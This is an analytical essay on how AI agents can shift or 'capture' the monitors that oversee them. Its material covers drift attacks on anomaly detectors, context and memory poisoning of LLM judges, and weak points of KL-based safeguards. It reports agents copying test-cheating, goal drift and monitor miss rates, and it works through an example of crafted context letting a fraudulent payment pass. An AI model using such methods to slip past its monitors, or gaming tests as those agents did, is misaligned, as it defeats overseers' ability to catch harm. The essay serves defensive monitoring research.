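Kloft and Laskov tested their bounds on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 recorded requests as harmless data. For harmful data, they used 69 attacks based on 20 known exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code). They set the radius so that the detector flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

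All 20 exploits lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary. When the adversary controlled all the new data, replacing between 2% and 35% of a 250-point window was enough to make the detector accept them. These attacks needed far less than three radii, which is a convenient number for arithmetic.

For an adversary who controlled only part of the data, the formula predicted that the share needed for success would be between 5.5% and 15.2%, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov tested the two extremes in simulation. For the most distant exploit, the predicted share was 15.2%, and the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. For the nearest, the predicted share was 5.5%, and the attack succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%. Both predictions were close, even though the formula uses only a few quantities to describe the traffic.

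The margin is thin for the nearest exploit, which lay 0.058 radii beyond the boundary. The cap for a 5% share is 0.053, slightly too small to reach it. With a 1% false alarm limit, the cap rises to 0.063 and no longer rules the attack out.

An adversary may find it very expensive to supply 15% of a popular website's traffic, because so many strangers send it requests. An invoice agent supplies more than that share of its monitor's data on its first day. The detector is also much simpler than most monitors of AI agents, so the exact numbers don't apply to them. The protection came from data the adversary couldn't influence, and that probably holds for those monitors too.

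### Whether the rest of the data stays clean

AI agents in a company often read each other's work. If they copy what they see, an agent that accounts for a small share of the data could indirectly affect much more of it. By contrast, visitors to a website don't normally read each other's requests, so one visitor's attack doesn't change how the others behave.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured such copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About four-fifths of them ran on one OpenAI model. The agents worked on programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code failed. They were told not to write code just to get past a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

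In one experiment, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they did post warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

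If a monitor learned what is normal from all the agents in such a network, the planted cheater would supply 1/256 of the data, for a cap of 0.004 radii. If 30% of the data pushed in the same direction, the cap would be 0.43 radii, more than twice the distance of the furthest exploit in the web test. This is only an illustration, because the bound is for points that all have the greatest possible effect, and copied cheats may have less. Still, it suggests that an operator can't calculate the cap from one agent's share unless the other agents are independent of it.

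Rejecting a harmful action may not stop it from spreading either. Kloft and Laskov's detector discards whatever it rejects, so a rejected point can't move the center directly. But Vaid's agents could still see rejected work. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then found the cheat in the team's record cheated too. If those imitations later enter the monitor's data, some may be close enough to normal for the monitor to accept. Keeping rejected work out of shared records might help, and Vaid suggests testing this.

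Vaid measured agents, not monitors. The experiments included no reference that learned from the agents' work, so we can't tell from them how far one would have moved. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The study is good evidence that agents can fail to be independent, but weak evidence about how often that happens in ordinary work.

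### Why some detectors resist drift

A running average doesn't capture how different measurements relate to each other. A detector that learns these relations may be harder to shift gradually. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested this in *Can't Boil This Frog* with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. Their detector raised an alarm when its reconstruction of sensor data from an industrial plant was too far off. They regularly retrained it on new data, but only on data that had raised no alarm.

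Kravchik and Shabtai used recordings from a small water treatment plant in Singapore and picked ten attacks that falsified a sensor, for example by reporting a low water level in a full tank until it overflowed. Retraining could not make any of the ten look normal at full size. They then shrank the attacks, and four went undetected. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of the four. The fourth had been too small to raise an alarm in the first place, and lowering the alarm threshold stopped it.

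The likely reason is that water level, inflow and pump activity physically constrain one another, so a network that learned to accept a false level would also misjudge ordinary readings and raise false alarms. When drift did work, it was quick. The three attacks that the added sensors stopped had each needed only one or two extra sequences of training data. The resistance came much more from a limit on how far the detector could move than from how slowly it moved. In tests on artificial signals, however, the amount of data needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set, which is roughly consistent with i/n.

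Later that year, however, the same two researchers and a third (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) found in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that drift could be effective against retrained detectors on both artificial and real plant data. The substantial resistance seen in the first study therefore does not hold in general.

Business records have some structure of this kind. An invoice should match a purchase order, a delivery and a bank account that the supplier has used before. A monitor's notion of normal should be harder to shift if the monitor learns these links than if it checks only amounts. But unlike laws of physics, the links depend on a company's purchasing procedure, which the company can change in an afternoon.

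### Freezing the reference

The simplest way to prevent gradual drift is to stop updating the reference. A monitor with a frozen reference can still miss slow change if each step stays within the variation it tolerates.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* examines gradual drift in four simulated walking robots. Each robot had a model that predicted its next sensor readings, and the prediction error served as the warning signal. After 300 normal steps, the experimenter distorted the robot's velocity readings for the remaining 700 steps, using one of 16 strengths and a distortion that either grew steadily or swung back and forth. Three types of detector checked whether the prediction errors had become larger, more variable, or higher than nearly all earlier ones. There were 80 runs for each combination.

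When errors grew steadily, the detectors almost never raised an alarm below a certain drift strength and almost always did slightly above it. This threshold depended on the robot and on the detector's settings, which could shift it about tenfold. Changing the size of the prediction model had little effect. On one robot, the detectors also raised alarms in 12% to 44% of the runs with almost no drift, which makes their successes there harder to interpret.

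No detector caught the oscillating errors at any strength. The paper's explanation is that the positive and negative deviations cancel out, but the errors' smaller size may also be part of the reason. A steady error accumulated at every step, and by the end of a run it was up to 700 times as large as the peak of an oscillating error with the same nominal strength. This weakens the experiments as evidence that periodic drift is undetectable in principle, but they do suggest that a monitor that looks for a lasting trend can miss changes that keep reversing.

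The one-legged robot often fell before any alarm went off. At one intermediate drift strength, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detector needed about 50 steps of data. The robot was already unstable and fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift. Even so, other monitors can also be too slow to prevent harm. For example, a monitor that needs 50 unusual payments to detect a change is of little use if the third payment empties the account.

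These experiments tested robots with corrupted observations, and they show how much slow change a fixed reference can let through. That weakness is different from having a reference that can be moved. The experiments don't show capture, because the robots weren't trying to get anything past a monitor, and both the prediction model and the record of normal errors stayed fixed.

*ConfGuard*, the monitor for maintenance agents, offers a partial remedy. In its tests, a fixed range of permitted values caught none of the attacks that pushed predictions downward within that range. A check that also accounted for time caught two kinds of attack on every machine before they did any harm. The limits of such a check can stay frozen while the values change.

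Freezing the reference causes the most trouble when behavior changes legitimately. If the cleaning firm raises its prices by 10% a year, its average invoice reaches $1,210 after two years, and a monitor frozen at $1,000 ± $200 flags the ordinary bill. Staff then either review more and more false alarms or widen the radius, which lets more fraud through. The comparison in *Where Does Detection Fail?* showed that whether updating works better depends on the detector.

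A frozen reference also preserves any flaws in its initial data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that research on corrupted training data for such detectors has focused on those that keep updating, and doesn't fully describe contamination of the normal data collected before deployment. If the invoice agent was already skipping phone calls during the pilot month, freezing that month's record makes the omission a permanent part of the reference.

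### Testing each update before accepting it

An operator can choose a middle course between freezing the reference and letting it learn freely. The monitor learns from new data, but the operator uses the new version only if it still performs well on a fixed set of test cases that the monitored system can't change. For the invoice agent, the set might hold 200 ordinary payments and 50 payments to changed, unverified accounts. If the new version accepts even one of the 50 as normal, the operator keeps the old one.

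This is close to a direct test for capture, because it checks whether actions that used to raise an alarm still do. It also works when the monitored system supplies all the new data, a case in which the cap on displacement gives no protection.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool with a reference that keeps learning. The tool checks whether coding agents are drifting from a user's instructions during long sessions. Its reference is a list of short sentences describing good and bad behavior, and the tool compares each user request with them. When a user marks an alarm as wrong, the tool multiplies the weight of the sentence that caused it by 0.7. When a user marks one as right, it multiplies the weight by 1.1. After five alarms marked wrong and none marked right, a sentence would have about 17% of its original weight. A user who routinely dismisses alarms could therefore weaken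 the reference very quickly.

The tool therefore scores each proposed update on a fixed set of test requests. It accepts the update only if the detector's AUROC improves by more than 0.005. It rejects any update that lowers the AUROC by more than 0.01, and marks the ones in between as marginal. It also records changes to the reference in a tamper-evident log, so an operator can find out when they happened.

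The main weakness is Wang's test set, which has 50 good and 50 bad requests. That makes 2,500 pairs to rank, so an AUROC improvement of 0.005 means ranking about 13 more pairs correctly, which could easily happen by chance. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.92 on these synthetic requests and 0.83 on requests from real sessions, which suggests that the test set is easier than actual use.

A fixed set also protects only against the harms it contains. An update could keep all 50 test frauds above the threshold and still make some other fraud look normal. This brings back part of the problem with lists of known harms, although the monitor can still flag unfamiliar actions that its reference doesn't yet count as normal.

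Legitimate changes make the test set outdated. If the company starts confirming new accounts through the bank instead of by phone, some test cases labeled as fraud may now look like approved payments, and the check will block a good update. Someone then has to relabel those cases, and should do so from the approved procedure and the bank's confirmations. Relabeling from the agent's recent payments would let the agent's habits into the test set as well.

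## How context changes what a fixed monitor expects

A language model calculates the probability of each action from the text before it, so its predictions change as that text changes, even after an operator freezes its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A monitor built on such a model can therefore start treating a strange payment as ordinary, without any retraining, after a few messages appear in its context that make the payment look expected. Context poisoning means placing material in a conversation, document or memory so that it changes what a model predicts or accepts next.

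If the invoice agent wrote the material, and the approved way of working would not have produced it, the result is capture. If an outsider wrote it and the agent only handled it as usual, the monitor makes the same mistake, but this isn't capture because the same text would also have appeared in the comparison history h₀.

### Prediction as a mixture of hypotheses

A common simplification treats the model as weighing several hypotheses about the kind of situation that produced the text. Each hypothesis Hₖ gives its own probability for an action *a*. The model's prediction is the average of these, weighted by how credible each hypothesis is given the context x:

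P(a | x) = Σₖ P(Hₖ | x) · P(a | Hₖ)

Bayes' rule updates the weights. For two hypotheses, it multiplies their prior odds by how much better one of them explains the context than the other:

P(H₂ | x) / P(H₁ | x) = [P(H₂) / P(H₁)] · [P(x | H₂) / P(x | H₁)]

Suppose the invoice agent's monitor has two hypotheses. Under "ordinary office", with a prior of 0.999, the harmful payment has a probability of 0.0001. Under "exceptional procedure", with a prior of 0.001, the company is doing something unusual, such as moving many suppliers to new accounts in a hurry, and the payment has a probability of 0.5. Before the monitor reads anything else,

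P(a) = 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0006

This gives a surprisal of 10.7 bits, which exceeds the monitor's threshold of 8 bits, so the monitor raises an alarm. Five items then appear in the context, each four times as likely under "exceptional procedure" as under "ordinary office". Together they multiply the odds of "exceptional procedure" by 4⁵ = 1,024, raising them from 1 to 999 to about even.

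| Context items | Weight of "exceptional procedure" | Surprisal of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10.7 bits |
| 1 | 0.4% | 8.9 bits |
| 2 | 1.6% | 7.0 bits |
| 3 | 6.0% | 5.0 bits |
| 4 | 20.4% | 3.3 bits |
| 5 | 50.6% | 2.0 bits |

The payment passes after only two items, when the monitor still gives "ordinary office" a weight of more than 98%. So a monitor can let an unusual action through while giving only a small weight to the possibility that something exceptional is going on. If the monitor measured the payment against "ordinary office" alone, the payment would stay at 13.3 bits however many items arrived.

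If the items really are independent and four times as likely in an exceptional situation, the monitor's updating is sound, and a careful accountant should update too. But the monitor lacks a third hypothesis, that somebody is producing the items to get the payment through.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie and Liang, 2021) proves, using a simplified model of text, that a version of this scheme can arise when a language model learns from documents that each have a hidden theme. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fits a two-hypothesis formula to three open language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers gave the models up to 128 example answers consistent with a certain personality and measured how likely the next answer was to match.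 On held-out data for the main model, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measurements.

However, evidence in their formula adds up more slowly than under Bayes' rule. The logarithm of the odds grows with N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is a fitted discount. With an illustrative exponent of 0.7, five items would count as about three, and the payment would end at 4.9 bits instead of 2.0, which would still pass. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports a deeper departure from Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian predictor's expectations shouldn't drift, on average, as it fills in missing data from its own predictions. The language models met this condition over short samples but violated it over longer ones. The mixture is therefore best treated as a rough guide to the direction of the change.

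### Scoring each step or the whole history

The context has a cost too, which a monitor that scores only the payment ignores. By the chain rule of probability, the surprisal of a whole history is the sum of the surprisals of its steps, each given everything before it:

s(x₁, …, x₅, a) = s(x₁) + s(x₂ | x₁) + … + s(a | x₁, …, x₅)

Suppose each of the five items has a probability of 1/8 under "ordinary office" and 1/2 under "exceptional procedure". The five items then make the payment less surprising, lowering it from 10.7 bits to 2.0, but they add 14.0 bits of their own, for a total of 16.0. The total can never fall below the original 10.7 bits, because the payment together with one particular context can't be more probable than the payment across all contexts.

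Scoring the whole history therefore recovers the surprisal that the context removed, but only once. After the first harmful payment, the weight of "exceptional procedure" exceeds 99.9%, and each further payment of the same kind adds only 1 bit. Ten such payments bring the total to 25 bits. If the monitor used only "ordinary office", the ten payments would come to 133 bits.

The recovered bits are also hard to detect in a long run. If an agent takes 200 harmless steps and the surprisal of each varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 bits, the total has a standard deviation of about 28 bits, so an extra 16 bits won't stand out. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports a similar problem with a different kind of score. The best standard detector using an average over all the steps of an agent's plan reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the share of anomalies caught)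 of 0.69. A network that read the steps in order reached 0.92 on comparable plans, but it also learned whether the plan fitted the task, so not all of the gain came from reading the steps in order.

The monitor has a more basic gap if it scores only the agent's actions and takes incoming messages and documents as given. The total then omits the 14 bits, unless the agent wrote those items itself. Even a complete total doesn't distinguish a fraud from a real change of procedure, since both would produce the same 16 bits.

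A cheaper option is to score each action twice, with its context and without it. The difference

s(a) − s(a | x) = 10.7 − 2.0 = 8.7 bits

measures how much the context did to make the payment acceptable. A large difference doesn't prove anything wrong, but it tells staff that they should look at the context as well as the payment.

### How far context moves assistants and agents

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured such changes by asking a model a question, having it carry out a task that filled its context, and asking the same question again. Some tasks were designed to change the model's position, through either a debate with another model or ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. In others, the model read texts of up to 80,000 words or did its own research online. They tested behavior as well as stated beliefs, for example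 by offering the model tools and having another model judge which position its choice of tool implied.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
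| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

In each cell, the first number is the percentage of stated beliefs that changed and the second is the percentage of behaviors. The two don't correspond closely. In debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behavior far more often than its stated beliefs, and GPT-5 did the reverse. Under persuasion, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while behavior kept changing as the conversation went on.

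These tests used assistants rather than monitors, and questions on which a change is relatively likely. For the debates, Geng and colleagues picked safety requests and moral dilemmas on which different models often disagree, and for the reading they used political survey questions. Whether an unverified payment is acceptable should be much less open to argument. Still, ordinary reading can change what a fixed model chooses to do, even when nobody is trying to persuade it, and that much carries over to monitors.

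Newer models seem to hold to their goals better than older ones, but they can still drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, told them to maximize profit, and sent them messages pressing for lower emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others held to the goal almost perfectly, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Several other models recognized the right goal but didn't fully return to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably did. Such a history had a quite different effect in a second setting, an emergency room, so these results are a poor guide to any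 particular deployment. But they do suggest that a model can resist direct pressure and still take its standard from a record of earlier actions, which is what a monitor reads.

### Tests on judges and guardrails

Direct tests on monitors find smaller effects than the worked example, but harmless text is enough to produce them. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied guardrails, which are models that label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. They had five guardrails judge 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages attached. The passages were harmless and shouldn't have affected the verdicts, but on average 10.9% of the verdicts on requests changed, and 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the guardrails judged answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. Attaching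 just one passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

The passages mostly pushed verdicts toward "safe". This helped on 1,569 harmless requests that only sound dangerous, and about two-thirds of the changed verdicts on requests were corrections. So a monitor that approves more when its context is full of ordinary prose will look better or worse depending on how many harmful cases the test contains.

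A judge's earlier verdicts can also shift its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of earlier verdicts that were 90% "yes" or 90% "no". These runs shifted later verdicts toward the majority by about five percentage points on average. The shift was roughly twice as large, in standardized terms, on items the model was initially uncertain about, and it was larger after mostly "no" runs than after mostly "yes" runs. Five earlier verdicts had the same effect as fifty, which doesn't fit a simple mixture in which evidence keeps adding up, and suggests that keeping a monitor's sessions short may not help much. The size of the effect is uncertain because 7% of the responses could not be read as a yes or a no, and the effect nearly vanishes under the least favorable assumption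 about them.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how seeing an earlier score affects a model's grading. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a certain score. That score was random and always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.71 points on average and it passed texts 22 percentage points less often, while Llama-3.1-8B's grades hardly changed. In a monitor, this added strictness would mean false alarms. A further test, on company data labeled by people, is closer to capture. Notes containing a wrong label turned 10.2% of correct judgments into that wrong label, and prevented 48% of the corrections that the judge would otherwise have made. If "already checked,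 harmless" works in the same way as those labels, one mistaken approval could make later reviews less likely to correct it.

Telling the monitor to disregard such material does not reliably fix the problem. In the grading test, a warning to ignore the note didn't reduce the overall effect, and neither did asking the model to reason step by step. She et al. tried a similar instruction, which made verdicts change less often in several cases. But for four of the five guardrails judging requests, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors.

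### Material that stays in memory

Many agents keep a memory of past solutions, preferences and instructions, and look up a few relevant records before each action. A false record can outlast the conversation and come back in every later task that resembles the first. If the monitor reads the same records to understand what the agent is doing, it reads the false one too.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, built a detector for such records and argue that the obvious signals, perplexity and relevance, are not enough. Perplexity measures how oddly a text is worded, and relevance measures how well a record matches the current task, but neither measures whether the record changes what the agent does. In their example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One is strange and highly relevant but has no effect. Another reads like routine guidance but contains an attacker's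 payment address. Only changing the second prevents the leak. This is a single constructed case, and the main experiments don't include a detector based on perplexity or relevance, so the argument is plausible but not well demonstrated.

DriftGuard measures the effect directly. During training, Pan and colleagues stop a recorded run just before an action, have a language model rewrite one memory to remove any harmful instruction while keeping its useful facts, and continue the run with both the original memory and the rewritten one. They do this three times for each memory and record whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded. Replaying runs is too slow for live use, so they train a seven-billion-parameter model to predict these four results from what is known before the action.

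With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the detector found 55% to 73% of the harmful memories in three benchmarks, at a false alarm rate of 10%. The best prompted model, Claude Opus 5 with examples, found 40% to 56%. In the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of the retrieved memories were harmful, so roughly four out of five alarms would be false. After an alarm, DriftGuard rewrites the memory rather than blocking an action, but needless rewrites also do harm. The task completion rate fell sharply when Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory. Against memories that have no effect until a certain topic comes up, DriftGuard cut the attack success rate in one benchmark from 77.4% to 3.3% and raised the task completion rate from 11.5% to 56.1%. It added about 1.5 seconds per task.

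Pan and colleagues tested the method on agents, so we don't yet know how well it would protect a monitor. But it would be easy to adapt, because the operator would only need to check whether a memory changes the monitor's verdict instead of the agent's next action.

### Scoring in a fresh context

The simplest defense is to start a new conversation for every check. Temkit recommends this for judges that would otherwise work through many items in one session. No relevant context is lost in that case, because the verdict on one forum comment shouldn't depend on the last ten. However, starting new conversations takes more computation. Mixing likely "yes" and likely "no" items in one session takes less, but leaves a slight drift toward "no".

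If the monitor sees an action without its history, the surprisal of the payment in the worked example returns to 10.7 bits and triggers the alarm. But so does every legitimate payment to a changed account, including those a clerk has just confirmed by phone. If 1% of harmless payments go to changed accounts, they alone produce a false alarm rate of 1%, and staff have to find the missing context themselves. Removing the history also rarely removes all context, since a payment has a reference field and the monitor still sees any explanation written there.

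A fresh-context score is therefore better for choosing which payments to review than for judging them. It can identify payments that would be strange without an explanation, and the monitor can then examine the explanation.

### Comparing verdicts with and without a passage

An operator can test how a passage affects the monitor's verdicts by removing it and running the monitor again. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change. It needs no labeled examples, so an operator can measure it on live traffic. Asking the monitor for its reasons is no substitute for this test. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that judges changed their verdicts in response to made-up labels about a text's age or author, but never mentioned the labels in their written justifications.

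But removing passages one at a time can make each look unimportant even when their combined effect is large. In the worked example, removing any one of the five items raises the surprisal from 2.0 to 3.3 bits, still far below the threshold. The payment raises an alarm again only when four of the five are gone. DriftGuard has the same limitation, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, because it changes one memory at a time. It is also not always possible to tell which passages to remove. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each political question, the models' views still shifted, and the shifts were not consistently smaller. The influence seems to have come from the texts as a whole.

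Testing every combination of passages is impractical for long contexts, since 50 passages have about 10¹⁵ combinations. The operator can instead remove everything from one source at a time, but must know where each passage came from.

### Tracking sources and limiting what the monitor reads

Knowing the sources also helps prevent overcounting. The factor of 1,024 assumed five independent items. If all five go back to one email, which the agent summarized in its notes, quoted in a ticket and saved to memory, they provide little more evidence than one item. One item leaves the payment at 8.9 bits, above the threshold. A monitor that receives the five as unlabeled text may count them separately, but source labels let an operator group them before scoring.

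Labels can go wrong when one agent hands work to another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this in a coding agent that can give tasks to subagents. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the main agent asks for looks authorized. Anthropic therefore has the monitor check the task when the main agent hands it over, while it's still visible whether a user asked for it.

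The same system's monitor, a Claude model that decides whether each risky action may go ahead, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tools, through which hostile text usually enters. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

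Anthropic tried other selections. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the monitor worse at catching actions of that last kind. The monitor had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things users had clearly asked for. Context can still mislead the monitor even with the chosen selection. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognized the danger but then treated something in the session as permission, such as earlier approval of a similar action.

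Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the monitor's rate didn't change with session length. One would hope for this stability from a monitor that reads little of the agent's text, though the study didn't isolate the cause. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they weren't protecting their own code.

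### When the context contains the real reason

The objection to all these defenses is that unusual actions often have good reasons, and those reasons are in the context. A company does sometimes move its suppliers to new accounts, and an employee who ignored every email about it could not do the job. A monitor that discards the context will block the work for which people most need a flexible agent.

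The objection is right that discarding all context hurts a monitor. The guardrails in She and colleagues' study corrected many of their false alarms when given more text, and Anthropic's monitor needed the user's messages to recognize permission. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked that monitor with artificial examples, Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The share of all attacks that the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%. The kind of context seems to matter more than the amount, since Anthropic added facts about the environment but had earlier removed the agent's own account and its tool outputs.

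For the invoice agent, this suggests letting a reason lower the surprisal only when it comes from someone with the authority to approve the payment, such as an announcement from the finance department. The agent's own note that everything is in order shouldn't lower it, and neither should an email from the supplier, because a fraudster would take over the supplier's mailbox first.

A harmful payment can still look normal when the reason given for it is true. Suppose the finance department really has moved 60 suppliers to new accounts, and says so. "Exceptional procedure" is then an accurate description, and payments to changed accounts are normal that week. If one of the 60 new accounts belongs to a stranger, the payment to it has a surprisal of about 1 bit, no passage in the context is false, and every source is legitimate. The announcement gives the reason for the changes but doesn't establish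 that this account is the supplier's. Somebody has to check the account number against a record that neither the agent nor the sender of the new details could have written.

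## Why closeness to predicted human behavior may not rule out harm

A monitor could use a person as its standard. Suppose its reference is a model trained on years of a careful clerk's work to predict what the clerk would do next. Suppose also that nobody has shifted this reference, either gradually or through the model's context. The clerk has never paid an unverified account, so one would expect an agent that stays close to the model's predictions not to pay one either.

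AI developers rely on a similar expectation. In reinforcement learning, they train a model to earn more reward. Because the reward never exactly matches what they want, they commonly penalize the model for moving too far from a version that only predicts human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this safeguard can fail, because a model can stay close to a prediction of what a person would do without staying close to what the person would do. The argument is about training, but much of it applies to monitors too.

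### Measuring distance from a person

The argument involves three policies, each of which gives a probability for every action in every situation. The trusted policy τ is the clerk's actual way of working. The base policy β is the model that has learned to imitate the clerk. The optimized policy π is the agent after training for reward. Developers usually measure how far π has moved from β by the KL divergence:

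KL(π‖β) = Σₐ π(a) · log₂[π(a) / β(a)]

This divergence is the average surprisal of the agent's actions under β, minus their average surprisal under π itself. An agent can therefore do many rare things without adding much to the divergence, as long as it does each about as often as β predicts. But if β gives a payment a probability of 1/1,000 and the agent always makes it, the divergence is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. If β gives the payment a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite.

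If the agent's KL divergence from β is limited to b bits, it can't make an outcome certain if that outcome had a probability below 2⁻ᵇ under β. This makes KL divergence attractive as a safety measure. Cohen and colleagues show that an alternative, total variation distance, is much worse. It measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, so a limit of 1% would allow fraud in 1% of cases even if fraud had zero probability under β.

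### When the reference itself is safe

The favorable case is quantilization, a method by Jessica Taylor that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked). A quantilizer starts from a distribution γ of actions that a trusted person might take. It ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the top share q. Since it chooses only within that share, it can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as γ does:

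Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

The expected harm from a quantilizer's actions is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under γ. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to write into the reward. If the clerk makes one fraudulent payment in 100,000 by mistake, a quantilizer that picks from the clerk's best 10% (q = 0.1) makes at most one in 10,000. Its divergence from γ is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

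Taylor's bound applies to a single choice. For separate payments whose costs add up, the factor stays at 10. But if a harm needs six steps in a row and the agent quantilizes at each one, the factor for the whole sequence can reach 10⁶. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The guarantee also requires γ itself, which is usually not available. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) trained quantilizers on recorded human play in three simulated tasks and identified having only samples from the human distribution as one source of error. The quantilizers did better than pure reward maximizers in all three tasks, but only one quantilizer, which controlled a hopping robot, did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball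 game that was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

A KL limit is weaker than Taylor's because it restricts an average rather than each action. Raising the probability of an action from one in a million to one in a thousand adds less than 0.01 bits to the KL divergence. If the reward enormously overstates that action's value, the agent gains a lot of mistaken reward with little increase in KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed, so this may not be a problem in current practice. But heavy-tailed errors would be a problem even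 with a perfect reference, whereas the argument of Cohen and colleagues depends on the reference being learned.

### Close to the imitation, far from the clerk

Suppose the clerk never pays an unverified account. The imitation has seen about 1,000 cases and can't be sure of "never", so it gives such a payment a probability of 0.1%. By the usual measure this is an excellent imitation. KL(τ‖β), which training tries to make small, is −log₂ 0.999, or 0.0014 bits. An agent that stays close to β can still be infinitely far from the clerk:

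| How often the agent pays the unverified account | Divergence from the imitation | Divergence from the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of cases | 0 bits | infinite |
| 10% of cases | 0.53 bits | infinite |
| Every time | 10 bits | infinite |

Cohen and colleagues prove in general that KL(π‖τ) can be infinite however small KL(π‖β) and KL(τ‖β) are. This can happen because training averages over what the clerk does, so it tests the imitation thoroughly on common actions but hardly at all on actions the clerk never takes, which are the ones that cause the harm.

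The paper's main theorem concerns situations in which imitation doesn't improve enough to solve this. In other situations, the 0.1% could fall to something like one in a million after a million cases.

### The theorem, premise by premise

The theorem assumes an idealized imitator that considers every behavior a computer program can describe. It averages the programs' predictions, weighting each program by its credibility, as in the mixture of hypotheses described earlier. Before any data arrive, a program L bits long has weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, can't be run exactly, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded prediction.

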